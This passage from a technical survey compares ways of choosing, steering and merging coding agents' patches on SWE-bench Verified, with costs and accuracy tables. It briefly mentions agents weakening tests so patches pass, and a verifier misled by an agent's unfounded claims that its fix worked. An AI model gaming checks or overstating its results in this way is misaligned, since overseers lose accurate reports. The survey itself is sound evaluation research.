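plus the cost of deciding which steps to check. The symbol α is the discounted price of rereading text that the provider has kept in memory, as a fraction of the normal price. The term c(x + βy) pays for a verifier to read the history and write its judgments, and z is the fraction by which better choices shorten the attempt.

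In one of their examples, reading costs four times as much as writing over an attempt, α is 0.2 and β is 2. With three candidates per checked step and no shortening, the formula gives these costs:

| Strategy | Cost relative to one attempt |
|---|---|
| Three complete attempts, before scoring | 3.00 |
| Every step checked, agent's own model as verifier | 2.92 |
| Every step checked, verifier free | 1.72 |
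| 5% of steps checked, agent's own model as verifier | 1.10 |
| 5% of steps checked, verifier free | 1.04 |

Checking every step would offset the compute it uses only if it shortened attempts by at least 42%, even if the verifier itself used no compute. Zou and colleagues observed reductions of at most 17% with one model and 19% with another. The saving therefore has to come from checking only a few steps.

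### Checking only the doubtful steps

Their system, SWE-Verifier, uses one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, as both a gate and a selector. As a gate, the model scores the action that the agent proposes. If the score reaches a threshold, the agent runs the action at once. Otherwise, the agent samples alternatives, and the model acts as a selector by scoring all the candidates. The agent then runs the highest-scoring valid action.

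To train the small model, Zou and colleagues collected 500 successful attempts by two strong models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on tasks from the SWE-smith training set. At each step, they sampled five possible actions from weaker and stronger models and discarded near-duplicates. They ran each remaining action from that point and recorded the output. GPT-5.6 read the outputs and wrote a prediction of each action's effect, an assessment of its progress, and a score against a shared checklist. The small model learned from about 30,000 of these labels to judge an action before the agent runs it. The best-performing version writes a checklist first and scores the action in a second call.

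They tested the system on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with two agent models:

| Method | MiniMax-M2.7: solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.47 ± 1.40% | 1.00 | 72.60 ± 0.53% | 1.00 |
| Agent's own model checks every step | 75.27 ± 1.86% | 3.35 | 72.67 ± 0.90% | 3.99 |
| Small model, untrained, doubtful steps | 76.93 ± 1.21% | 1.20 | 73.60 ± 0.35% | 1.17 |
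| Small model, trained to give a score only | 76.93 ± 0.95% | 1.05 | 73.20 ± 0.35% | 1.11 |
| Small model, trained to write a checklist first | 77.20 ± 0.87% | 1.09 | 74.27 ± 1.01% | 1.13 |

The best version checked fewer than 4% of steps. With MiniMax-M2.7, it solved more tasks than a language model did by choosing among three finished attempts, though perfect selection among those three would have solved 82.2%. It also cost less than a third as much, not counting the small model's own computing.

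The gains are eight or nine tasks out of 500, which is not much larger than the variation between runs. If the ± figures are standard deviations over three runs, the gains are 1.8 standard errors for MiniMax-M2.7 and 2.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With so few runs, the usual 5% test requires about 2.8 standard errors. All four selective versions beat the unchecked agent on both models, which adds some support, but the versions tested on each model share one baseline.

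The score-only version's results also call for caution. With MiniMax-M2.7, it checked 0.45% of steps, or about one step for every five tasks, so at least four-fifths of its attempts ran exactly as they would have without it. Yet it solved about seven more tasks than the baseline. Either those few checks were very well timed or part of the gain is luck.

Zou and colleagues also chose the thresholds for MiniMax-M2.7 using 202 of the same 500 tasks. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they used one untuned threshold for every version, so it is the cleaner test.

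The small model was better at deciding when to check than at choosing an action. On the 202 tasks, the trained score-only version solved 72.3% when it checked 0.47% of steps and 67.2% when it checked all of them. Zou and colleagues suggest this is because the model's training examples contrasted quite different actions, while candidates from a single agent often differ only slightly.

### Branching at uncertain steps

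Mao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EGSS*, use the agent model's own uncertainty to decide where to intervene. At each step they compute the entropy of its choice of tool,

H = −Σ P(a) log P(a),

where P(a) is the probability of choosing tool a. Entropy is near zero when one tool is almost certain, and highest when all the tools are equally likely. Most steps in their data had low entropy, because the next move was a routine one such as reading a file. At the rare high-entropy steps, the system samples the next action four times, and a small trained judge decides which partial attempts to continue.

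This method still produces several patches and selects one at the end, so it can be compared directly with independent sampling. With eight attempts by Kimi-K2-Instruct, branching raised coverage on SWE-bench Verified from 74.2% to 78.8%. With the same test-based selector, it raised the share of tasks solved from 67.6% to 72.2%. With GLM-4.6, coverage rose by 3.0 points and the share of tasks solved by 4.2 points. Branching also used 28% fewer tokens on average than independent sampling.

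These figures are inexact, since Mao and colleagues report 70.6% in one table and 68.4% in another for four branched attempts with Kimi-K2-Instruct. But coverage rose in all seven combinations of model and pool size they tried, so the improvement in the pool is probably real.

### Building a patch from several attempts

Steering an attempt doesn't help when each finished patch contains only part of the fix. This can happen in one SWE-bench Verified task, where Django's command for opening a database shell started the database program with an empty set of environment variables instead of letting it inherit Django's own. The fix requires changing one function to return the right value and another to pass it on.

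Yang and colleagues had patches for this bug from six systems, and all six failed the hidden tests. Some repaired only the first function, some repaired only the second, and the rest added tests or comments without completing the fix. No selector could have solved the task by choosing among these patches, but a patch that combined the two partial repairs passed.

Their program, PatchFusion, produced that patch in four steps, without running tests or calling a model:

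1. It merges identical patches and counts how many systems submitted each one.
2. It groups patches that change the same files and share identifiers, then ranks the groups by total support, number of variants, similarity and concentration in few files.
3. It picks one patch from the top group as a base, favouring patches that several systems submitted or that resemble the others.
4. It splits the patches into small edits, each a stretch of original code and its replacement. It rebuilds the base from edits that more than one patch contains, and drops the rest.

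The program keeps a rebuilt patch to a single function only if it is shorter than the base and has better support. Otherwise, the program may join edits from up to three places, provided at least two patches make each edit. In the Django example, each half of the repair appeared in three of the six patches.

Because the final patch need not come from the pool, pass@k is no longer an upper limit. In Yang and colleagues' results, merging raised the number of solved tasks from 421 with selection alone to 426, still below the pass@k count of 443 tasks that at least one system had solved. Compared with the best single system, which solved 396, PatchFusion gained 41 tasks and lost 11, a split far too uneven to be chance.

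Most of that advantage came from selection. Merging won five tasks and lost none (p = 0.06). On a second benchmark, with bugs in several programming languages, it won six and lost none, so the two results together are convincing. Across both benchmarks, eight of the successful merged patches matched no submitted patch, though in some of those cases the pool may have contained a correct patch that wasn't chosen.

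Merging patches with a language model worked badly for Yang and colleagues. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 396 tasks when asked to choose one of the candidate patches, but 317 when asked to write a final patch from the same candidates. Of the patches it wrote, 96 could not be applied to the code. On 92 tasks, it wrote a new patch that failed although one of the candidates was correct.

Patches from six different systems are also unusually good material for merging. Yang and colleagues tried the method on 371 Java bugs, using ten samples from a single model. Merging raised the number of patches that passed the available tests from 78 to 87. But the program solved only 58% of the bugs for which some sample passed, compared with at least 92% on the six-system pools and their subsets. A developer who runs one agent several times will probably get results closer to 58%.

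### Letting test results direct the search

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, use the result of each attempt to decide whether and where to try again. Their search plans up to eight attempts, each pairing a suspected location with a repair approach. The agent writes a script that should reproduce the bug. The search runs the script on the patched code and again with the patch removed, then gives the patch a score:

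| Result | Score | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| Script fails without the patch and passes with it; existing tests pass; script runs the changed lines | 1.2 | Stop |
| Script fails without the patch and passes with it, but one of the other checks is missing | 1.0 | Stop |
| Script passes with the patch; no verdict without it | 0.3 | Continue |
| No usable result | 0 | Continue |
| Script passes with and without the patch | 0 | Drop this location |

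With the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-30B, the search solved 52.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 46.8% for a control with eight samples per task. The search averaged 3.12 attempts per task and used 48.1% as many agent steps as the control.

Running the script without the patch was the most important part. When Mohsin and colleagues removed that check, the search solved 47.4% of tasks, about the same as the control. Removing early stopping didn't change the number of tasks solved, but it raised the number of steps per solved task from 503 to 728.

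It is unclear how the control was scored and how much money or time the search saves. The control's 46.8% is almost identical to the 46.7% pass@8 that the same model reached on 270 of the tasks, so the control may count a task as solved if any of its eight samples was correct. If so, the search did better than a perfect selector would have done with those samples. The 52% saving is in agent steps, which leaves out differences in tokens per step and the time spent running tests. Because the search runs every script twice, it probably saves less than 52% in money or time.

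### When independent attempts do better

Mohsin and colleagues also tried simpler ways of directing the same model, and several did worse than independent retries, which solved 44.2% of tasks:

- The agent chose several likely locations in advance and made one attempt at each. This solved 42.0%.
- The agent reviewed its own patch up to three times. This solved 36.8%, and about four in five reviews changed no code.
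- The system banned a location after an attempt there had failed its checks. This solved 45.0%, only four tasks more than independent retries.

Planning different locations forces the agent away from its best guess before there is any evidence against it. When the agent instead reviews its work, it mostly confirms what it has already done.

Changing how the agent works can be even worse. In a preliminary experiment, Zou and colleagues told the agent that a verifier would choose among its proposed actions and asked it to propose varied ones. Attempts became shorter, but the share of tasks solved fell from 75.5% to about 70%. The agent's behavior changed most early in the attempt, when it would normally move from exploring the code to fixing it.

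Agents could also exchange findings while they work, but this would spread wrong diagnoses to every attempt as well as correct ones. Zhao and colleagues tested a similar idea by adding one repair system's evidence to another's prompt, but running the two systems separately would have achieved most of the gain.

Steering seems to help when it is based on a concrete result, such as a script that passes both with and without the patch. If the only guidance is a plan made in advance or the agent's opinion of its own work, independent attempts are safer.

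### What finished attempts cost

Defenders of ordinary best-of-N can reply that it is more practical than its total computation suggests. Independent attempts can all run at the same time, so eight take only as long as the slowest, whereas a search that drops a location because of an earlier failure has to wait for that failure. Independent attempts also need no changes to the agent, and Sunkaraneni and colleagues note that many of the judgments can run in parallel too.

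Their results suggest that the total cost can be modest with a small model. On their pool of eight GPT-5.4 nano attempts per task, selection cost $0.97 per task with one vote per pair of patches and $1.10 with three. Using three votes solved 76.2% of tasks. Over 500 tasks, the extra votes would cost $65 and solve about three more tasks, or roughly $19 per additional task.

For comparison, Sunkaraneni and colleagues cite a single run of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking, that solved 76.4% of tasks at $1.05 per task. They warn that this is not a controlled comparison, because provider settings, caching and computing budgets differ. If the figures are taken at face value, the small model with a selector only matched the stronger model's price and accuracy, so a developer with access to both would have little reason to prefer the more complicated system.

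Judging attempts can also take more tokens than generating them. Han and colleagues measured both for the agent DeepSWE-Preview with 16 attempts per task. Generation took about 850,000 tokens, and the usual verification took another 1,035,000 because a second language model had to read every trajectory.

Their filter, LatentSift, avoids most of that reading. It saves the agent model's internal states, the lists of numbers the model computes to represent the text it is processing. LatentSift saves these states for the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the output it receives. It measures whether each state is closer to states from past successes or past failures, giving more weight to later steps. An attempt scores well on this measure only if it ranks well in all three categories. LatentSift averages this score with that of a small trained classifier and sends only the better half of the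 attempts to tests and the language-model verifier.

On DeepSWE-Preview, this cut verification by 62%, from 1,035,000 tokens to 392,000. Counting the attempts themselves, the reduction is about 34%, and the whole procedure still uses about 23 times as many tokens as one attempt. Accuracy hardly changed, at 60.1% compared with 59.3%. When the 16 attempts included a correct patch, the half that LatentSift kept still included one 97.7% of the time, compared with 93.2% for a random half.

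The saving was about 49% on another agent, R2EGym-32B. LatentSift solved 47.7% of tasks there, compared with 46.6% for the agent's usual verifier and 49.7% for a different verifier that used twice as many tokens.

LatentSift needs the model's internal states, which companies that sell access to closed models don't normally provide. A much cruder filter, which anyone can use, keeps the half of the attempts with the fewest steps. When Han and colleagues used this filter and left the later stages unchanged, they solved 58.4% of tasks with DeepSWE-Preview and 47.6% with R2EGym-32B, respectively 1.7 and 0.1 points below LatentSift.

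## What running code reveals about a patch

Most of the selectors described so far run tests at some point, because a test result depends on what a patch does, not on how convincing it looks. A selector can't run the hidden tests, so its own tests are useful only to the extent that they pass and fail the same patches the hidden tests would.

### Existing tests, reproduction scripts and test matrices

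The repository's existing tests mostly show whether a patch has broken something, but a correct patch can also fail them if it changes behaviour that an old test expects. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) partly avoids this problem by keeping whichever patches pass the most existing tests, so an outdated test that every patch fails eliminates none of them. But if a wrong patch preserves the old behaviour, it will pass the outdated test and the correct patches will be eliminated.

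A reproduction script, which the agent writes from the bug report, should fail on the unpatched code and pass once a correct patch is applied. A selector can check only the first condition, because it doesn't know which patches are correct.

Researchers have the human fix, so they can check both conditions, but a script that meets both may still accept faulty patches. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) tests scripts on deliberately faulty variants of the human fix. It calls a script "lax" if it meets both conditions but accepts many of these variants, and "misaligned" if it rejects the human fix.

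A test matrix, like the one in the Kozuchi selector, runs every attempt's script on every attempt's patch, so that no patch is tested only with the script from its own attempt, which may share its mistake. The selector usually picks the patch that passes the most scripts.

### A wrong test that wins the vote

Suppose five attempts at the username bug each produce a patch and a test. Three patches reject a name that ends in a newline, as the hidden tests require. The other two remove the newline and save the name. The tests differ too:

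| | Tests 1 and 2: no saved name ends in a newline | Test 3: the name is rejected | Tests 4 and 5: the name is saved without the newline | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches 1, 2 and 3 (reject the name) | pass | pass | fail | 3 of 5 |
| Patches 4 and 5 (remove the newline) | pass | fail | pass | 4 of 5 |

The vote selects a wrong patch, although three of the five are correct and a random pick would succeed 60% of the time. Tests 1 and 2 match the bug report, but every patch passes them, so they don't affect the choice. Among the remaining tests, two that share a mistake outweigh one correct test.

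In ten attempts with the same proportions, the wrong patches would get eight passes and the correct ones six. The existing tests wouldn't help either, because none of them includes a name that ends in a newline.

### CodeMonkeys

Several of the researchers who ran Brown and colleagues' 250-attempt experiment later built a system that also chooses among its patches. *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports the system's run on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

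The system first finds the relevant code. A cheap model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, reads every Python file outside the test directories and marks those related to the issue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks the marked files, and the system puts up to 128,000 tokens of code into the prompt. For 92.6% of tasks, the prompt includes every file that the human fix changes.

Claude then produces a patch and a test in two stages:

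1. It writes a script from the issue alone, runs it on the unrepaired code and revises it. The script should exit with code 0 if the bug is fixed and code 2 if it isn't.
2. In a new conversation, it receives the code and the script, and writes a patch. It sees the script's output with and without the patch, and can revise either one.

Each stage allows up to eight rounds. Claude must be able to revise the script in the second stage because a script developed only on unrepaired code may report a failure regardless of the patch. The system repeats both stages ten times, producing ten patches and ten scripts per task.

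To choose a patch, it runs every script on every patch and keeps the three patches that pass the most, breaking ties in favor of the shorter patch. Claude then compares these three in a final selection run. It writes a new script meant to tell them apart, sees the output for each patch and for the unrepaired code, and either writes another script or picks a patch.

Ehrlich and colleagues compared this procedure with simpler ones on the same patches:

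| Way of choosing | Tasks solved | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 45.8% | 0% |
| Claude reads all ten patches | 52.0% | 26% |
| Vote by generated tests | 53.0% | 30% |
| Vote keeps three, Claude reads them | 55.6% | 41% |
| Vote keeps three, Claude writes new tests | 57.4% | 48% |
| Perfect selection | 69.8% | 100% |

Voting and reading worked about equally well separately and better when combined. Writing new tests in the last step added only 1.8 percentage points, or nine tasks. Even the full procedure failed to select a correct patch for 62 of the 349 tasks that had one.

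The whole experiment cost about $2,292, or $4.58 per task. Writing and revising patches accounted for 60% of that, and the first drafts of the scripts for 19%. The final selection runs cost $132 and solved 22 more tasks than voting alone. That is $6 per additional task, compared with about $8 per solved task for the system as a whole.

Ehrlich and colleagues also applied the selection run to a pool of five patches per task, one from CodeMonkeys and one from each of the top four systems on the leaderboard. The selected patches solved 66.2% of tasks, compared with 62.8% for the best single system. A random pick would have solved 60.9% and a perfect selector 80.8%, so the selection run closed only 27% of that gap. These patches were probably harder to tell apart because each was already its system's final choice. The selection run also had no vote to narrow the candidates first.

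CodeMonkeys never ran the repositories' existing tests, which its developers list as an obvious improvement.

### R2E-Gym's two verifiers

Jain and colleagues did use the existing tests. They also compared execution-based verification, which runs the patches, with execution-free verification, which only reads them. For each SWE-bench Verified task, they had 26 attempts by an agent they had trained from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

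The execution-based verifier uses a second model, which learned to write tests from 2,203 examples of Claude 3.5 Sonnet doing so. This model explores the repository, including its existing tests, and writes a script with ten tests. A patch's score is the number of generated tests it passes, or zero if another patch passes more of the existing tests.

The execution-free verifier is a 14-billion-parameter model that reads the issue, the whole trajectory and the patch, and answers YES or NO to whether the patch is correct. Its score is

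P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)),

where the probabilities are those the model gives to the two answers.

Both verifiers improved on a random pick and then levelled off as the pool grew:

| Way of choosing from 26 attempts | Tasks solved | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4% | 0% |
| Execution-free verifier | 42.8% | 28% |
| Execution-based verifier | 43.7% | 31% |
| Execution-free verifier and existing tests | 47.4% | 43% |
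| Both verifiers combined | 51.0% | 55% |
| Perfect selection | 64.4% | 100% |

This pool's average may not be 34.4%. Iyengar's later analysis of R2E-Gym data found an average of 32.5%, which would raise the combined recovery to 58%.

The execution-based verifier levelled off mainly because of ties. Jain and colleagues call a test distinguishing if the best result among correct patches differs from the best result among wrong ones. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the generated tests met this standard. The standard is strict, since a test that rejects nine of ten wrong patches but passes the tenth doesn't meet it. Many tests passed on the unrepaired code, so they didn't reproduce the bug. Many others failed even with the human fix, mostly because the tests had errors.

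Jain and colleagues call a test toxic if some wrong patch passes it and every correct patch fails it, as with tests 4 and 5 in the username example. Toxic tests were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the tests on some tasks.

The execution-free verifier rarely produces ties, but it relies partly on the agent's own account of its work. When Jain and colleagues trained a version on the patch alone, the attempts it selected solved 37.6% of tasks instead of 42.8%. In one example, the verifier judged an incorrect patch for a SymPy bug to be correct, and the passages it gave the most attention were the agent's claims that it had reproduced the issue and that the fix worked.

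The combined selector keeps the patches with the highest execution-free scores, applies the existing tests to them, and then ranks the survivors by

number of generated tests passed + execution-free score.

The execution-free score is at most 1, so it normally can't outweigh a single test and only breaks ties. It also filters out poor patches before a toxic test can favour them. Without this filter, the combination solved 49.8% of tasks instead of 51.0%, a difference of only six tasks.

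Spending on more tests may help more than spending on more attempts. Adding five attempts to an initial 16 raised the result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while adding five runs of the testing agent instead raised it to 49.3% and usually cost less.

### The same recipe with a stronger agent

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) applied this combination to DeepSWE-Preview, an agent trained by reinforcement learning on R2E-Gym's tasks. A single attempt solved an average of 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified over 16 runs. Selection raised this to 57.9% with eight attempts and 59% with 16. Perfect selection from 16 would have solved 71.0%.

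Recovery was therefore 58%, close to the figure for R2E-Gym. The selection gap was also similar, at 12 points compared with 13.4. The stronger agent solved more tasks, but on about one task in eight the selector still chose a wrong patch when a correct one was available. Doubling the pool from eight attempts to 16 added about one point.

Han and colleagues repeated both procedures on new pools. DeepSWE-Preview's result was almost the same, at 59.3%, but R2E-Gym's agent reached only 46.6%, below the 49.4% that Jain and colleagues had reported for 16 attempts. One possible reason is that Han and colleagues generated a single set of tests per task, while Jain and colleagues drew seven samples from the testing agent.

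Writing tests took a fifth of the verification tokens in the repeated DeepSWE-Preview experiment. Running the tests uses no tokens but requires a working copy of the software for each patch.

### Laboratories' scores from parallel attempts

Anthropic used a similar approach for some of its published scores in 2025. According to *Introducing Claude 4*, its "high compute" method was to sample several attempts in parallel, discard patches that broke the repository's visible regression tests, and use an internal scoring model to pick from the rest. The visible tests therefore check only whether a patch breaks existing behaviour, and selecting one that fixes the bug depends on the scoring model.

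Anthropic reported a single-attempt score alongside each of these results. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it averaged that score over ten trials, and R&D World gives 82% for the parallel procedure. Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* lists both scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they cover only 489 of the 500 tasks.

| Model | Single attempt | Chosen from parallel attempts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
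| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.3% | 6.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 6.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 7.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82% | 4.8 points |

The Claude 4 announcement gives neither the number of attempts nor pass@k, so we can't calculate recovery or how many correct patches the procedure missed. It also doesn't separate the tests' contribution from the scoring model's. The nearest public comparison is R2E-Gym's combination of existing tests and an execution-free verifier, which gained 13 points over a single attempt, but its agent was much weaker and had more room to improve.

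A score from parallel attempts is not comparable with another laboratory's single-attempt score. For example, Sonnet 4 scored 80.2% with parallel attempts and Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% with a single attempt, though Sonnet 4.5 is better when both models get one attempt.

It is unclear whether laboratories still report scores from parallel attempts for new models. In one list of SWE-bench Verified results, which includes models released up to May 2026, none of the top six entries is labeled as using parallel attempts, and one is explicitly an average over four attempts. But the list may leave out parallel scores, because Sonnet 4.5's parallel score of 82% would rank second and isn't among the six.

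### How well newer models write tests

Current models write better tests than R2E-Gym's testing agent, which is old by the standards of 2026. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the improvement in *SWEPatchTest*. They collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks in ten programming languages and used the benchmarks' official tests to label each patch correct or wrong. They then had 12 agent configurations write tests from the issues and ran those tests on every patch.

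On 59% of tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's tests failed on the unrepaired code and passed with the human fix. They classified every patch correctly on only 9.2% of tasks. Classifying every patch correctly is very demanding because the average task has about 133 patches, whereas a selector only needs to rank a correct patch first.

The rates for individual patches are more informative. The last column below applies Iyengar's formula for the precision ceiling to them, assuming that 30% of attempts are correct:

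| Model that wrote the tests | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Precision ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.8% | 85.9% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 50.2% | 88.6% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.2% | 83.7% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 74.1% | 56% |

These ceilings are rough, since they use averages across tasks and count a wrong patch as accepted whenever a test run gives no clear verdict on it, but they show why the best tests depend on the size of the pool. If the selector submits nothing when the tests reject every patch, it would succeed 49% of the time with four attempts using Opus 4.8's lenient tests, compared with 42% using GPT-5.6-sol's strict ones. With 16 attempts, it would do better with the strict tests, at 64% compared with 56%, because a large pool usually contains a correct patch that they accept.

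A single accuracy figure would hide this trade-off. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns that a filter that rejects nearly everything can look accurate when most candidates are wrong. If 90% of patches are wrong, rejecting every patch is 90% accurate but leaves nothing to submit.

Lu and colleagues removed tasks where most models could easily reproduce the bug, so these rates are probably lower than they would be on ordinary tasks. On the tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.6-sol's tests accepted 79% of correct patches and rejected 83% of wrong ones.

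One of those tasks concerns the web server Caddy, which failed to start if its `default_bind` setting listed more than one address. GPT-5.6-sol's test reproduced the crash and passed with the human fix. But unlike the official tests, it didn't check the order of the addresses, and it required an error when the setting was empty. As a result, it accepted only 49% of the correct patches and rejected 66% of the wrong ones. The issue mentions neither the order nor the empty setting, so a more careful reading would not have revealed which order the official tests expected.

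### Searching for a test that separates the patches

Generated tests often don't help choose a patch because every candidate gets the same result. *TestGRAD* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) runs the current test suite on all the candidate patches and looks for a test that some pass and others fail. If there is none, a language model edits the suite by adding tests, updating outdated ones or deleting obsolete ones, and the system tries again. The system records edits that failed to separate the patches so the model can avoid repeating them. Once a test separates the patches, a checker agent makes the final choice.

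With patches from four agents that all used MiniMax-M2.7, the system solved 84.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 79.2% for a single agent and 80.6% for the best competing selector. Replacing the search for a separating test with a count of tests passed lowered the system's score by 3.4 points, nearly all of its lead over the competing selector. Removing the repeated attempts at writing tests lowered the score by 9.2 points, to below that of a single agent.

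These results suggest that a few tests aimed at the differences between patches are more useful than many tests written from the issue alone. But a test can separate patches and still be wrong. In the username example, test 4 would end the search at once, because the two wrong patches pass it and the three correct ones fail. The checker would then have to decide whether Django should reject the name or remove the newline. The checker can't settle that by running more code, and has to reread the bug report and read the patches.

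## How well models choose by reading patches

A selector that only reads needs no working copy of the project and no usable tests. It can also consider whether a patch answers the bug report, which a badly chosen test can't show. The risk is that a wrong patch may read as well as a correct one. There are five main designs:

- A trained scorer reads an attempt and gives the probability that it is correct.
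- A model explores the repository and writes a rubric, or checklist, and a judge marks each patch against it.
- A simulator reads the code and predicts what a test run would report.
- A judge compares attempts in pairs, as Sunkaraneni and colleagues' comparators did.
- An agent gathers evidence about each attempt, which usually means running some code as well.

### Trained scorers

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced trained verifiers for bug-fixing agents. SWE-Gym is a set of 2,438 tasks from 11 Python repositories, all with runnable tests. Agents attempted the tasks, and the tests labelled each attempt as a success or a failure. Pan and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,636 of these trajectories to answer YES or NO to whether an attempt succeeded. The selector submits the attempt with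 the highest probability of YES, a method R2E-Gym later used in the execution-free half of its hybrid verifier. Pan and colleagues' agent solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt and 32.0% when the verifier chose among several.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RM*, kept the YES/NO design and enlarged the rest. Their verifier learned from about 100,000 trajectories in about 170 repositories, and it can read 256,000 tokens at once, compared with 32,000 for SWE-Gym's. They made 32 attempts per task with each of three agents and gave every verifier the same attempts:

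| Way of choosing | OpenHands-LM-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 37.2% | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| SWE-Gym verifier (reads) | 41.6% | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE verifier (reads) | 44.6% | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| Agentless (runs tests) | 42.4% | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE verifier (runs tests) | 44.2% | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-RM (reads) | 48.8% | 62.0% | 74.6% |

SWE-Gym's verifier did no better than a random pick on the two Qwen agents, and the length of the trajectories may be part of the reason. When Shum and colleagues limited their own verifier's context to 32,000 tokens, only 12.5% of trajectories fitted and its choices solved 67.4% of tasks. With 256,000 tokens, every trajectory fitted and its choices solved 74.4%. With 16,000 tokens, almost none fitted, so its choices were close to random and solved 66.8%. That is close to the 67.0% single-attempt score,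 which suggests that 67.0% is a fair baseline for this pool.

The amount of training data also mattered, since best@k could fall as the pool grew when there were fewer than 5,000 training examples. Shum and colleagues attribute this to the greater chance that a larger pool contains an unfamiliar kind of trajectory, because a single wrong attempt with a mistakenly high score can be selected over correct ones. Yano and colleagues' analysis predicts the same decline when the scores of wrong answers vary widely.

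SWE-RM beat DeepSWE's test-based verifier by 4.6 to 7.4 points, so reading patches can work better than running generated tests. But Shum and colleagues tested the two halves of DeepSWE's selector separately, so their comparison leaves out any gain from combining them, such as the one R2E-Gym found.

### Why a good selector can be a bad reward

Shum and colleagues also used their verifiers to train agents by reinforcement learning, which makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Two early verifiers, A and B, were almost equally good at selection. A raised the share of solved tasks by 4.7 points and B raised it by 4.5. When the researchers used the verifiers' scores as rewards, the agent trained with A improved steadily, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

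Two other measures separated them. A ranked correct attempts above wrong ones more often, with an AUC of 0.764 compared with 0.669 for B. A was also better calibrated, meaning that its scores were closer to the real chance of success. To measure calibration, Shum and colleagues sorted the attempts into ten bins by score and calculated the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share of correct attempts in bin b − average score in bin b|,

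where n_b is the number of attempts in bin b and n is the total. If attempts with an average score of 0.9 are correct only 60% of the time, their bin has an error of 0.3. The ECE was 0.077 for A and 0.210 for B.

Selection depends only on which attempt ranks first in each pool, so a verifier that puts a correct attempt first out of 32 can score the other 31 inaccurately without lowering selection accuracy. But in reinforcement learning, every score affects the agent. When a wrong attempt scores higher than a correct one, training reinforces the wrong one more, and inflated scores reward the agent for work that usually fails.

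Calibration alone can't change which patch is selected, because halving every score leaves the patches in the same order. It matters when a selector uses a fixed threshold, for example to stop sampling at the first acceptable patch or to submit nothing when all the scores are low.

AUC is also a poor guide to how well a verifier selects, which only best@k measures reliably. On Qwen3-Coder-Flash's attempts, SWE-Gym's verifier and SWE-RM had nearly the same AUC (0.776 and 0.783), but the attempts they chose solved 51.2% and 62.0% of tasks. Shum and colleagues computed AUC over all 16,000 attempts together, so their figures, like Iyengar's overall figure, partly reflect how well a verifier tells easy tasks from hard ones.

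### A checklist written from the repository

Raghavendra and colleagues divided the reading between two models. The first explores the repository and writes a rubric for the task before any patch is graded. Its items ask whether the edits are small and in the right place, whether they meet the requirements in the issue, whether the patch avoids tricks such as weakening tests, and whether the code should run correctly. Each item i has a weight w_i of 1, 2 or 3. The second model reads a patch and gives each item a mark s_i of 1 or 0, and the patch's score is

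Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i.

A model writes more specific rubric items when it has access to the repository. For one bug in a parser, the rubric required a `visit_Compare` method in the class `EvaluateFalseTransformer`. Without the repository, the same model's rubric required only a change to the code that handles relational operators. The more specific item is easier to grade, but it would also reject a correct fix that didn't use that method. Removing repository access lowered best@16 by 4.0 points for one agent and 1.4 for another.

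Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics and GPT-5 marked 16 attempts per task from each of two Qwen agents. For comparison, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote a set of tests and a reference patch for each task:

| Way of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Recovery | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 22.6% | 0% | 39.6% | 0% |
| Patch most similar to the others | 33.2% | 37% | 47.6% | 31% |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 38% | 49.0% | 36% |
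| Similarity to the reference patch | 35.0% | 43% | 49.6% | 38% |
| GPT-5 judges the patch directly | 37.1% | 50% | 50.2% | 41% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 62% | 54.2% | 56% |
| Perfect selection | 51.4% | 100% | 65.6% | 100% |

The rubrics beat tests written by the same model by 5 to 7 points, and cost $0.29 per task instead of $0.52. But the tests were a fairly weak baseline. Sonnet 4.5 wrote one test file per task and didn't target the differences between the patches, although targeting them was the most useful step in *TestGRAD*.

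A larger problem is that the rubric writer, Sonnet 4.5, was much stronger than the agents. It solves about 77% of these tasks in a single attempt, so a developer with access to it would do better to have it write the patch. When Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote the rubrics for its own attempts, best@16 was only about 45%, a recovery of roughly 21%, even though GPT-5 did the marking. Nearly two-thirds of the gain therefore depended on the stronger writer.

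Smaller models can learn some of this skill. Qwen3-32B chose patches better when trained on 2,000 examples of Sonnet 4.5 writing rubrics than when trained to answer YES or NO about a patch. Which model graded the patches mattered less. Best@16 was 52.6% with GPT-5-mini as the grader and 55.0% with GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, each plus or minus about 2.2 points.

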